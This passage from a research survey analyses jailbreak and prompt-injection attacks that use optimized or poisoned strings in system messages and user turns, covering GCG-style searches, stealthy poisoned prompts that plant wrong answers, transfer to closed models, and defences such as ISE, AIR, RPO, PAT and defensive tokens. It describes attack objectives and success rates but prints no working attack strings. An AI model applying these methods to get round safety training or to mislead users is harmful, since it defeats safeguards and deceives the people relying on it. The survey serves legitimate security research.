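Pham and Le (2025), in *SPECTRE*, the paper since renamed *PARASITE*, do search for a hostile system message. As the first section described, their attacker publishes a prompt that works normally except on a few chosen questions. Let $Q_t$ be the targeted questions $x$, each paired with a wrong answer $y_{\text{adv}}$, and let $Q_b$ be ordinary questions with their correct answers $y_{\text{true}}$. The search looks for a system prompt $p$ that minimizes

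$$L(p) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_t}\big[-\log P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid p, x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q_b}\big[-\log P(y_{\text{true}} \mid p, x)\big].$$

The first term rewards wrong answers to the targeted questions, and the second rewards correct answers to everything else. To stay inconspicuous, the prompt must have low perplexity and must not resemble a targeted question. The attacker has only black-box access, so the method approximates these probabilities by checking whether the model's answers match the desired ones.

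In the first stage, GPT-4o-mini writes a candidate prompt, reviews the questions on which it failed and writes a better one. The second stage edits single words. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the loss most, then works through the most influential words, trying four kinds of typo (such as swapping two letters or hitting a neighbouring key) and a synonym for each. It keeps the best edit for each word if that edit lowers the loss. GCG also measures candidates and keeps the best, but it first uses a gradient to shortlist them.

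In one published example, a poisoned prompt makes DeepSeek-7B call the physicist Christian Doppler German, though he was Austrian. The prompt never mentions Doppler and reads like clumsy but ordinary advice to give short, precise answers.

In the main experiment, the attack aimed for any wrong answer to a targeted question. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The targeted questions were paraphrases that the search had not used.

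| Model | Other questions: ordinary → poisoned prompt | Targeted questions: ordinary → poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73 → 64 | 54 → 33 |
| Llama-2-13B | 85 → 67 | 97 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52 → 44 | 100 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 → 50 | 95 → 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 → 71 | 99 → 52 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 69 → 61 | 100 → 69 |

On every model, performance fell more on the targeted questions than on the others. The drop on other questions was usually modest but reached 18 points on Llama-2-13B, enough for a careful user to notice. The figures for the two closed models are less certain because each was tested on only ten targeted questions. Pham and Le estimate the cost at about two dollars per question.

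In a second experiment, Pham and Le tried to plant a particular false answer, such as a common misconception about health or history. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two options, its score for the planted answer rose from 42 with an ordinary prompt to 73 with a poisoned one. On open questions, the score rose only from 59 to 62, which is poor evidence for their conclusion that the attack had changed the model's underlying beliefs. The scoring method assigns each open answer to whichever listed option it most resembles, so a model can score well for the planted answer without any attack.

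Pham and Le discuss GCG but didn't run it. Their closest comparison is ECLIPSE, a jailbreak method in which a language model proposes suffixes, which they adapted to write system prompts. The resulting prompts were conspicuous gibberish and harmed answers indiscriminately. On Llama-2-7B, the F1 score was about 5 on targeted questions and 4 on others, compared with 61 and 66 with no system prompt. GPT-5, used as a detector, flagged about 81% of the ECLIPSE prompts and fewer than 7% of Pham and Le's. Gibberish in the system message can therefore change a model's behaviour drastically, but this experiment didn't test whether it makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

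The rest of the paper leaves that question open too. Pham and Le deliberately chose trivia and misconceptions and excluded instructions for causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests from anyone, but models have no comparable training against a developer who wants a wrong answer about Doppler. A system prompt that gets a model to answer trivia wrongly may therefore fail to get it to give harmful instructions.

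The paper's tests of defences also suggest that most of the effect comes from the prompt's content, and that exact tokens matter less here than for a GCG string. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased the poisoned prompts and removed any typos, Qwen2.5-7B's score for the planted answers in the two-option test fell only from 73 to 64.

### Plain instructions and long conversations

Guo and Cai attacked the system prompt without any search. Their simplest attack added a blunt instruction, such as to lower every score by 0.3 in a task that rated the emotion of sentences. They tried such instructions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, with tasks that included spotting spam, finding security flaws in code and judging logical arguments. They rated the attack highly effective every time. They argue that the models complied because the instructions were clear and broke none of the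 models' rules.

Guo and Cai tested the instruction both in the API's system field and at the start of the user's message, and gave both versions the top rating. The ratings have only three levels and no success rates behind them, so they can't establish that the two positions are equally effective. They do show that a plain instruction may not need the system role's privilege when nothing in the prompt conflicts with it.

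A second attack put false examples in the system prompt instead of an instruction, such as "It is a sunny day" and "today is Friday", both rated as unhappy. On their own, such examples mainly affected sentences about the weather or the date. The effect spread to other topics when earlier exchanges were in the model's context. The attacker would first submit a sentence about receiving chocolate on a Friday and another about a picnic on a sunny day, and the model would score both too low. A later sentence about chocolate at a picnic would then also get a low score, although it mentioned neither the weather nor the date.

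This attack persists because the application resends the system prompt with every request and because the conversation history accumulates the model's distorted answers, which serve as further bad examples. A suffix in a single user message normally persists only through the answer it produced. However, Guo and Cai's attacker also wrote the first few user messages, which someone who only publishes a prompt couldn't do. Guo and Cai simulated the conversation by repeating the last five exchanges and summarizing older ones, so the results may differ in products that handle history another way.

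A third attack used examples with correct conclusions but faulty reasoning. It worked well on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 but poorly on the smaller DeepSeek-R1. The larger R1 sometimes detected the faulty logic and hesitated. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step in the user's message didn't help unless the user also spelled out the correct steps. In the code task, the attack still affected the model heavily even with hints about which flaws to look for.

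None of this shows how an optimized string's effect would persist over a long conversation. Guo and Cai's false examples had a meaning that later turns could reinforce, but a gibberish string may have none.

### Building privilege into the tokens

If a system message gets its authority from a few role markers, that authority may weaken as the text gets longer. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason for the role vectors from the first section, a method they call Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE). Let $w_{z_j}$ be the usual vector for the token at position $j$, and let $r_j$ be its role, which is system, user, data or output. The model starts from

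$$w_{z_j} + s_{r_j},$$

where $s_{r_j}$ is a vector that the model learns for that role.

Wu and colleagues tested ISE on Llama-2-13B with handwritten attacks, hidden in data, that told the model to print a particular word. After training on ordinary examples, the model resisted 66% of the attacks with ISE and 51% with role markers alone. The most effective attack faked a finished answer to the user's question and then gave a new instruction. The model resisted it 40% of the time with ISE and 7% without. After training on examples of such attacks, the model resisted about 99% with either method, but when new versions placed hostile text at both ends of the data, it resisted 90% with ISE and 83% with markers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited protection against jailbreaks that adapt to the defence.

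Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a label added only at the input would fade as it passed through the network. Their method, AIR, adds a new role vector at every layer:

$$h_j^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_j^{(\ell)} + s_{r_j}^{(\ell)}.$$

On Llama-3.1-8B, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the model's total.

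They did test their method with GCG. The attacker put a sentence in the data part of the prompt telling the model to print a fixed phrase. GCG, with full access to the defended model, optimized 100 tokens placed just before that sentence. All versions of the models first learned to follow instructions, and the defended ones then trained on examples of injected instructions. One training method, supervised fine-tuning, showed the model correct answers. The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it to prefer a correct answer over a hijacked one.

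| Model and training | Role markers | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 77.5% of the time on the smallest model and 99.5% on the other two. AIR had the lowest success rate in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report that AIR cut success by a factor of at least 1.6 compared with the next best method, but in the last row the factor is only 1.4. ISE did worse than markers on the 3-billion-parameter model, so labelling every token doesn't always help.

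The results also show that handwritten attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. All three defences, including the versions with role markers that GCG defeated up to 88% of the time, stopped nearly all handwritten attacks. The success rates against AIR might rise with a longer search, since GCG ran for 200 steps against the DPO models and only 50 against the others, compared with 500 in its original experiments.

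### Could a stronger hierarchy help a hostile system message?

Defences like ISE and AIR might make a hostile system message more dangerous, though neither study tested one. A model that ignores instructions in data because of their low rank might more readily obey the high-ranked system message. This is plausible because a role vector marks a token's rank regardless of whether its author is honest, but some of the studies' results count against it.

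Kariyappa and Suh assigned system and user instructions to the same level, with data below them, so AIR couldn't have made the system message outrank the user in their tests. At most, their results concern the authority of both kinds of instruction over data. ISE can separate system from user text, and Wu and colleagues used that separation in some of their tests, but the attacker still wrote only as the user or in data.

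One of Kariyappa and Suh's tests comes closer. They inserted an extra instruction into either the privileged part of the prompt or the data, and checked whether the model followed it. With DPO, AIR did best at both following the privileged instruction and ignoring the one in the data. But with ordinary fine-tuning, some AIR models followed privileged instructions less often than models with no defence. Better resistance to instructions in the data therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to follow privileged ones. The extra instructions were also harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse them.

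In the experiment by Wang and colleagues in the first section, by contrast, hierarchy training made GPT-3.5 better at resisting a hostile sentence in the system message, perhaps by teaching it to recognize suspicious phrases. The training might not help as much against an optimized string, which might contain no such phrase.

A defence could also give the system message more authority over the user's instructions but none over the model's safety training. On one version of their model, Wu and colleagues found that ISE improved resistance to harmful requests in all six categories they examined, by up to 18 points. The attacks were in the user turn, but the result does not suggest that role labels weaken refusals in general.

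Testing the inference would require two copies of a model that differ only in how they mark roles. Both would need training to refuse dangerous requests, which neither study included in its fine-tuning. An experimenter would then run GCG on each copy, both in the system message and at the end of the user turn. If stronger enforcement makes hostile system text more effective, the system message should have a larger advantage over the suffix on the copy with stronger labels.

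### The missing control

Anyone who can put an adversarial string in the system message can also put plain English there, so an optimized string is useful to an attacker only if it achieves something plain English cannot. None of these studies compared the two on requests that models refuse.

Guo and Cai's blunt instructions show that plain text did very well when the goal was only a wrong answer. Pham and Le's ordinary prompt was benign, so they didn't test a direct order to give the wrong answer. Such an order might have worked better than their search, but it would have broken their rule against resembling the targeted question. Their search is useful because it hides the attack, whereas a GCG string is recognizable as gibberish.

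In Hofer and colleagues' experiments with tool results, a hostile sentence almost always failed on its own. Adding optimized tokens made it succeed more often, but readable attacks worked better still. A plain instruction should be more effective in the system message than in a tool result, so optimized tokens would help less there.

A useful experiment would compare an ordinary system message, a plain instruction to comply, an optimized string, and the instruction with the string attached. Whoever writes the plain instruction should get one try for each final candidate the search produces. Random tokens in the same place would again serve as a control. The experiment needs the ordinary message because even a polite, harmless one raised attack success by 29 points in the 2024 study.

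Overall success rates may still not show what the string contributes. If the plain instruction and the string each work on 40 of 100 requests, an attacker who tries both could succeed on anywhere from 40, if they work on the same requests, to 80, if they have none in common. The experiment should therefore count the requests on which the string works and the plain instruction fails, and compare that number with how many a second plain instruction would add.

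Developers are not allowed to override rules like OpenAI's, so the plain instruction should fail on the most dangerous requests. An optimized string could help most on those requests, provided the model still refuses them after several well-written attempts to persuade it in plain English.

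## Optimized text that defends instead of attacks

Several groups have used much the same token search as GCG to defend models. They look for a short, fixed string that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the deployer's software adds it to every prompt. The string has to work on requests that nobody has written yet, as would an optimized string in a hostile system message. If defensive strings work, a few optimized tokens can steer a model's responses to many later requests. That wouldn't show that such tokens can steer a model towards compliance as easily as towards refusal.

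### A search that includes the attacker

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, introduced a method called RPO. Let $u$ be the user's text, $d$ the defensive string and $C(u,d)$ the prompt that contains both. An attacker can disguise a harmful request $x$ in many ways, which form the set $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and picks the version that makes agreement most probable:

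$$u^\star(d) = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{A}(x)} -\log P\big(y_{\text{agree}} \mid C(u,d)\big).$$

The defender looks for the string that makes a refusal most probable against that choice:

$$\min_d \; -\log P\big(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid C(u^\star(d),\, d)\big).$$

Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, because the defender prepares for the attacker's best move.

The search alternates between attack and defense. Every 50 steps, it tries attacks on 25 AdvBench requests with the current defensive string in place and keeps the most effective one for each request. The attacks come from GCG, from PAIR (in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request) and from a fixed handwritten jailbreak. Between these rounds, GCG-style steps swap tokens in the defensive string to make refusals more likely across all 25 requests. After 500 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the search produced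 a single 20-token string.

Zhou and colleagues place RPO's string after the user's request rather than at the front of the prompt. They describe it as going "after the user input as a component of the system prompt", which is odd because a chat template normally puts the system message first. The description leaves unclear whether the tokens carry a system marker or a user marker. Either way, the string is close to the answer, where an attacker's suffix would also go.

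The table shows attack success rates without and with the string. JailbreakBench and HarmBench are sets of 100 and 400 harmful requests.

| Model | PAIR, JailbreakBench | PAIR, HarmBench | Handwritten attack, JailbreakBench | Average of six attacks, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 79% → 70% | 48.0% → 29.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 0% → 0% | 9.7% → 3.2% |
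| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 0% → 0% | 27.2% → 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 0% → 0% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

Developers have long since replaced the models tested, but the results show that a string optimized on one open model affected two closed ones. The size of the effect depended heavily on the test. Against PAIR on GPT-4, the string cut the success rate by 44 points on JailbreakBench and by less than 3 on HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker HarmBench results to unfamiliar attacks and requests. But the string was optimized against PAIR, so the difference for that attack must come from the requests, the particular attack prompts or the way each benchmark judges answers.

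RPO also stopped every GCG attack on JailbreakBench, but this was not a hard test, because a filter for improbable text let through at most 1% of them.

### A guard prefix in the user turn

*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PAT, a method that adds a 15-token defensive string to the front of the user's message. The developer's software inserts the string, but it is still a prefix in the user turn, so causal attention applies to it as it would to an adversarial string in that position.

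The search again has two sides. One GCG step changes a 20-token attack suffix $a$, shared by 25 harmful requests, to make agreement more probable. The next changes the guard prefix $d$ to lower a joint loss:

$$\alpha\,\big[-\log P\big(y_{\text{help}} \mid C(b,d)\big)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\big[-\log P\big(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid C(x + a,\, d)\big)\big].$$

Here $b$ is a harmless question that someone typed into Bing, $y_{\text{help}}$ is a normal answer to it, and $x + a$ is a harmful request followed by the attack suffix. With $\alpha = 0$, a prefix that made the model refuse everything would score perfectly. A larger $\alpha$ protects ordinary answers but reduces security somewhat.

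On AdvBench, the defensive text cut the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose slightly on both models, and scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 0.3 points. A prefix optimized on two Vicuna models also worked on closed models, cutting PAIR's success rate from 63% to 5% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4. MMLU scores fell more on these models, by 3.8 points on GPT-3.5 and 1.5 points on GPT-4.

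Some of these rates may be too low. Mo and colleagues scored three of the five attacks with a keyword test whose list of refusal phrases includes "Hello" and "It seems". If a model responded to the gibberish with "It seems your message contains an error" and then answered the request, the test would still count a refusal. GPT-4 judged the other two attacks, PAIR and TAP, which avoids this problem, and the drops there are similar in size.

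Mo and colleagues also tested a readable system message telling the model to put safety before helpfulness. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered the average attack success rate to 1.4%, almost as low as PAT's optimized prefix did. On Vicuna, every attack succeeded exactly as often as with no defence. The closed models became much safer with the readable message, but their MT-Bench scores fell to 5.57 on GPT-3.5 and 6.28 on GPT-4, compared with 8.06 and 8.77 with the prefix. The readable message therefore provided most of the security on three of these four models without a token search, and on the two closed ones the search mainly preserved usefulness.

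### Learned vectors at the start of the prompt

A defender who controls the model can add vectors that correspond to no token. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, place five of them before everything else in the prompt, including the beginning-of-text marker. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the vectors $t$ to minimize

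$$-\log P\big(y \mid [t;\, x]\big),$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt and $y$ is the model's own answer to the prompt without an attack. Half the training prompts contain a hostile instruction hidden in data. The method teaches the model to ignore such instructions, and Chen and colleagues say that it does not apply to users who ask for something harmful.

One of their tests directly compares vectors at the front of the prompt with vectors at the end, using the same model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), training loss and number of vectors for both. The attacks are handwritten, and the win rate is the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's.

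| Number of vectors | At the start: win rate | At the start: attack success | At the end: win rate | At the end: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 0.5% | 10.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 28.5% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 29.0% | 0% | 14.6% | 0% |

With no defence, the win rate was 29.1% and attacks succeeded 69.2% of the time. Vectors in either position stopped nearly all the attacks, so the test can't show which position gives more control over them. But vectors at the end ruined ordinary answers, while those at the start barely affected them. Chen and colleagues suggest that vectors at the start can attend to all the tokens that follow, but under causal attention, the later tokens attend to the vectors. Vectors right before the answer may disturb it more directly, or the training settings may have suited only vectors at the start.

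Real text probably could not do the same. The learned vectors are over 100 times as large as those of ordinary tokens, and Chen and colleagues think it almost impossible to find tokens with a similar effect. For their closest text-based comparison, they used a language model to search for a readable defensive system prompt. This prompt lowered GCG's average success rate on four models from about 95% to about 70%, but answer quality dropped sharply.

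Others have since adopted the method. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, adds learned vectors to the front of a Llama-3.1-8B model's input.

*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed defence cannot adapt to the request. A fixed string in the system message has this limitation. The paper's method reads the model's activation at the request's last token, partway through the network. A small second network turns that activation into one defensive vector and inserts it after the request for the remaining layers to use. The paper reports that this works better than fixed strings and vectors, especially on models with weak safety training and on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

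### Attackers who know about the defence

The attacks on PAT had low success rates when the attackers didn't know about the guard prefix. Mo and colleagues then repeated four of the attacks, giving the attackers full knowledge of the prefix. One of the four, AutoDAN, searches for more readable strings than GCG does.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B: no prefix | Vicuna-7B: attacker unaware | Vicuna-7B: attacker aware | Llama-2-7B: no prefix | Llama-2-7B: attacker unaware | Llama-2-7B: attacker aware |
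|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

The prefix still helped, but much less. Learned vectors show the same pattern against hidden instructions. On AlpacaFarm, one of Chen and colleagues' five sets of test prompts, handwritten attacks succeeded against the vectors less than 5% of the time on all four models. GCG attacks optimized against the vectors succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, compared with 95.2% without a defence. On the other four sets, which did not include GCG, the success rate against the vectors reached 20% on one model.

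RPO appeared to be an exception in Zhou and colleagues' own test, where GCG optimized against the defensive string succeeded only 1% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama-2. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked RPO with stronger searches and succeeded on 96% to 98% of HarmBench requests, so the original test probably used too weak an attack.

Zhou and colleagues also claim a theoretical guarantee against unfamiliar attacks. However, their formula compares the defended model under the attacks used in training with the undefended model under unfamiliar attacks, so it does not limit how often unfamiliar attacks succeed against the defended model.

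Defences that don't rely on text in the prompt can share this weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks tailored to the defence did better than fixed ones against every type of defence it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *SecOPD* (2026), training a model with Meta-SecAlign to ignore hidden instructions cut the success rate of one set of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%, but an attacker trained against that model succeeded 94.0% of the time. The paper's own training method held such an attacker to 9.0%, so a defence can withstand this kind of test, though that method changes the model's weights.

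### How far the analogy goes

PAT is the better evidence for what a string at the front of the prompt can do, because its tokens come before the request. The same 15 tokens led Vicuna to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. A short fixed string at the front can therefore have an effect that depends on the request, even though causal attention keeps the string's own vectors the same for every request.

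A hostile string would have to work against the model's training, though. Llama-2 already tends to refuse harmful requests, so a defensive string only needs to restore a refusal that the attack has suppressed. Zhou and colleagues saw no needless refusals with RPO, even though their loss had no term for harmless requests, which suggests to them that the string strengthens an existing tendency.

They also report that finding a defensive string took about an eighth as much computation as finding a GCG suffix, and attribute this to the same tendency. But the saving may reflect only their choice of settings, because both methods ran for 500 steps, and GCG tested 512 candidates at each step while RPO tested 64. The smaller search was evidently enough for the defence, but without a GCG run of the same size, we can't tell how much easier the task was.

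If defensive strings depend on existing refusal training, they should work less well on models with little of it. The evidence on Vicuna is mixed. RPO barely reduced the handwritten attack's success there, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's lack of safety training. PAT worked very well on Vicuna, perhaps because its search used that model, whereas RPO's string came from Llama-2. A token search may therefore be able to strengthen even a weak tendency to refuse if it runs on the model itself, though this is far short of overcoming a strong one.

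Defensive and attacking strings also have different targets. A defensive string can raise the probability of much the same words every time, because "I cannot help with that" is an adequate reply to a question about explosives and to one about fraud. A string that makes the model comply has no such shared target, as the comparison with the GPT-2 experiment showed, and the answers also have to be useful. A defensive string's success is therefore weak evidence that an attacking string of the same length could work.

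Attacking with optimized text is easier than defending with it in one respect. A defensive string has to withstand people who can search for ways around it after the defender has finished. The users of a poisoned system prompt normally don't know that it contains a hostile string, so they aren't trying to defeat it. The model's safety training does oppose the string, but that training ended before the attacker's search began. The failures of RPO and PAT against informed attackers are therefore not a reason to think that a hostile string in the system message would fail.

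## Whether optimized strings carry over to closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini private, so attackers have to optimize a string on an open model and then transfer it to these models. In the published tests, the string was in the user turn or in a tool result. Many of those tests don't report how often the attack succeeds without the string, so they can overstate the string's effect.

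### The claim from 2023

Zou and colleagues made these strings famous by reporting that they worked on commercial chatbots. They optimized universal suffixes on 25 harmful requests and summed the loss over several open models, so that the suffixes wouldn't depend on the quirks of just one. Two suffixes came from the Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a third came from those two plus two Guanaco models. They tested the suffixes on 388 new requests.

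| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

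These results concern early model versions that the providers have since replaced. Even at the time, the strings almost never worked on Claude 2. The best-known figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, are close to those in the last row, where each request got up to four tries. A single 20-token suffix reached at most 47% on GPT-3.5 and 35% on GPT-4. For PaLM-2, each try also involved sampling eight answers and counted as a success if any of them was harmful.

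Still, with no string, GPT-3.5 complied with fewer than 2% of the requests, so the suffixes clearly had an effect. More optimization didn't always help. In the run on four models, success on models not used in the search, including closed ones, rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models kept improving. The search had apparently started to fit features shared only by the models it was optimizing against. *AmpleGCG* (2024) makes a related criticism of GCG, that keeping only the suffix with the lowest loss discards many others that work.

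### A re-examination on thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models, which they could examine more closely. They optimized three strings on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models. They replaced the keyword test with the classifier Llama Guard and reported only the increase over the rate without a string. They also used a more varied set of requests, because 25 of those in the original AdvBench contain the word "bomb".

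Transfer was inconsistent. Some strings worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B but failed on OpenChat-3.5. They did worst on Llama-2, Gemma and Starling, which had been trained with preference optimization to favour better answers over worse ones. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

Optimizing on these resistant models didn't produce strings that transferred either. Strings optimized on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. But the searches had often failed on the source model too. Strings optimized on Llama-2-13B raised harmful answers on that model by an average of only 4 points, so there was little success to transfer. Meade and colleagues say that transferable strings for such models may exist, but that GCG doesn't find them reliably.

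A model's refusals of ordinary requests are a poor guide to how it will respond to an optimized string, as a side experiment by Meade and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned a raw Llama-2 model on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of harmful requests, the copy gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time, close to the original's 0%. Yet GCG broke the copy within a few steps, while the original was much harder to break. A closed model that refuses every plain request could be as vulnerable as the copy or as resistant as the original.

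The defender's system message may also explain some of the models' resistance. Meade and colleagues list the same long message, which forbids harmful answers, for Llama-2, Starling and OpenChat. Vicuna and Guanaco had only a short description of a helpful assistant. OpenChat had no preference optimization for safety, so the message might explain why it resisted. As an earlier section described, a similar message cut the success of one set of readable attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 7%. But Gemma resisted without a system message, and strings did transfer to a model that had learned to refuse with the long message in its prompts, so preference optimization remains the better explanation.

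Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, using the old keyword test, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from this because OpenAI could have patched the models against these strings, and outsiders didn't know what filters or system prompts were used with the models.

### What transferable suffixes have in common

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict transfer. For each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model, and then tried the suffixes on the other requests. Most of their analysis therefore concerns transfer to new requests on the same model, and only a small part concerns transfer to new models.

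Three of their measures use the refusal direction. Let $r$ be that direction, $h(x)$ the activation at the end of the prompt for request $x$ alone, and $h(x,a)$ the activation with suffix $a$ added. The measures are:

- refusal connectivity, $r \cdot h(x)$, which is how strongly the request activates refusal before any attack;
- suffix push, $r \cdot h(x) - r \cdot h(x,a)$, which is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal;
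- orthogonal shift, which is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

For example, if $r$ is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 2) to (2, 3), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 1.

The table shows how each measure related to success in a statistical model that included all three. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of success when that measure increases by one standard deviation.

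| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor. A one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2. Refusal connectivity matters most on Vicuna, and the orthogonal shift raises the odds on two models and lowers them on the other two. Similarity of meaning between a new request and the one used in the search explains less than 5% of the variation in success, compared with 19% to 69% for the three measures together.

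These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also tried adding suffix push to the GCG loss on Llama 3.2. The share of successful attacks rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, and fell below 1.4% at the two strongest settings. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the share from 1.5% to 2.7% in a much smaller test. The measures are therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for increasing it. They also require a model's activations, so outsiders can't calculate them for GPT or Claude.

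Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes optimized on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. This difference could mean that optimizing on a resistant model produces better strings, or only that Qwen is easy to attack. Testing both sets of strings on a third model would help separate these explanations.

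Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that test in *TrapSuffix*, trying strings from three open models on the same closed models.

| Strings optimized on | Success on the source model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Vicuna-13B | 81% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Llama-3-8B was the hardest of the three source models to attack, and its strings did best on both GPT models and on average. This lends some support to the idea that strings from resistant models transfer better, although Qwen's strings did slightly better on Gemini. With only three source models, some other feature of Llama-3 could be responsible.

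### Asking for less from the search

A GCG search tries to make the model begin its response with an exact sentence. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement hurts transfer. A model might give a harmful answer in its own words and format, but the loss would penalize every difference from the target. The search then works to force one model into unnatural wording, and the resulting string suits only that model. They loosened the objective to reduce this forcing.

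With Llama-3-8B as the source, the average success rate on seven other models, only two of them closed, rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. The rates below are averages over three runs on 200 requests.

| Target | Ordinary objective | Looser objective |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models, average | 15% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Most of the improvement came from open models with weak defences, such as Vicuna and Qwen2, where the success rate reached nearly 90%. Gemma stayed at about 11% and GPT-4 at about 14%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to stronger models remains difficult. The new version also added some plain English to the prompt, so the improvement can't be attributed to the optimized tokens alone.

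Results on closed models depended heavily on the requests. On GPT-4, the same strings succeeded 59.4% of the time with requests derived from regulations and company policies, and 15.4% of the time with questions collected from real attacks. On GPT-3.5, the figures were 85.2% and 10.9%. Without a test of the requests alone, it is hard to know how many GPT-4 would have answered anyway.

Unlike Zou and colleagues, Yang and colleagues put their optimized text at the front of the user turn, before the request. They chose this position after comparing it with the end on Llama-3-8B. Under the ordinary objective, the two positions had similar success rates on both the source model and the target models. Under the looser objective, the search at the front made the whole target text likely, while the search at the end did not. This is one of the few results in which the front has a clear advantage,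 but it comes from one source model and depends on a particular objective, under which the comparison measured loss rather than harmful answers.

The study also weakens one explanation of the 2023 results, that strings optimized on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on conversations people had shared from ChatGPT. Strings optimized on Llama-2 and Llama-3 with the ordinary objective also worked on GPT-3.5 about half the time, so GPT-3.5 may simply have been an easy target.

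### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

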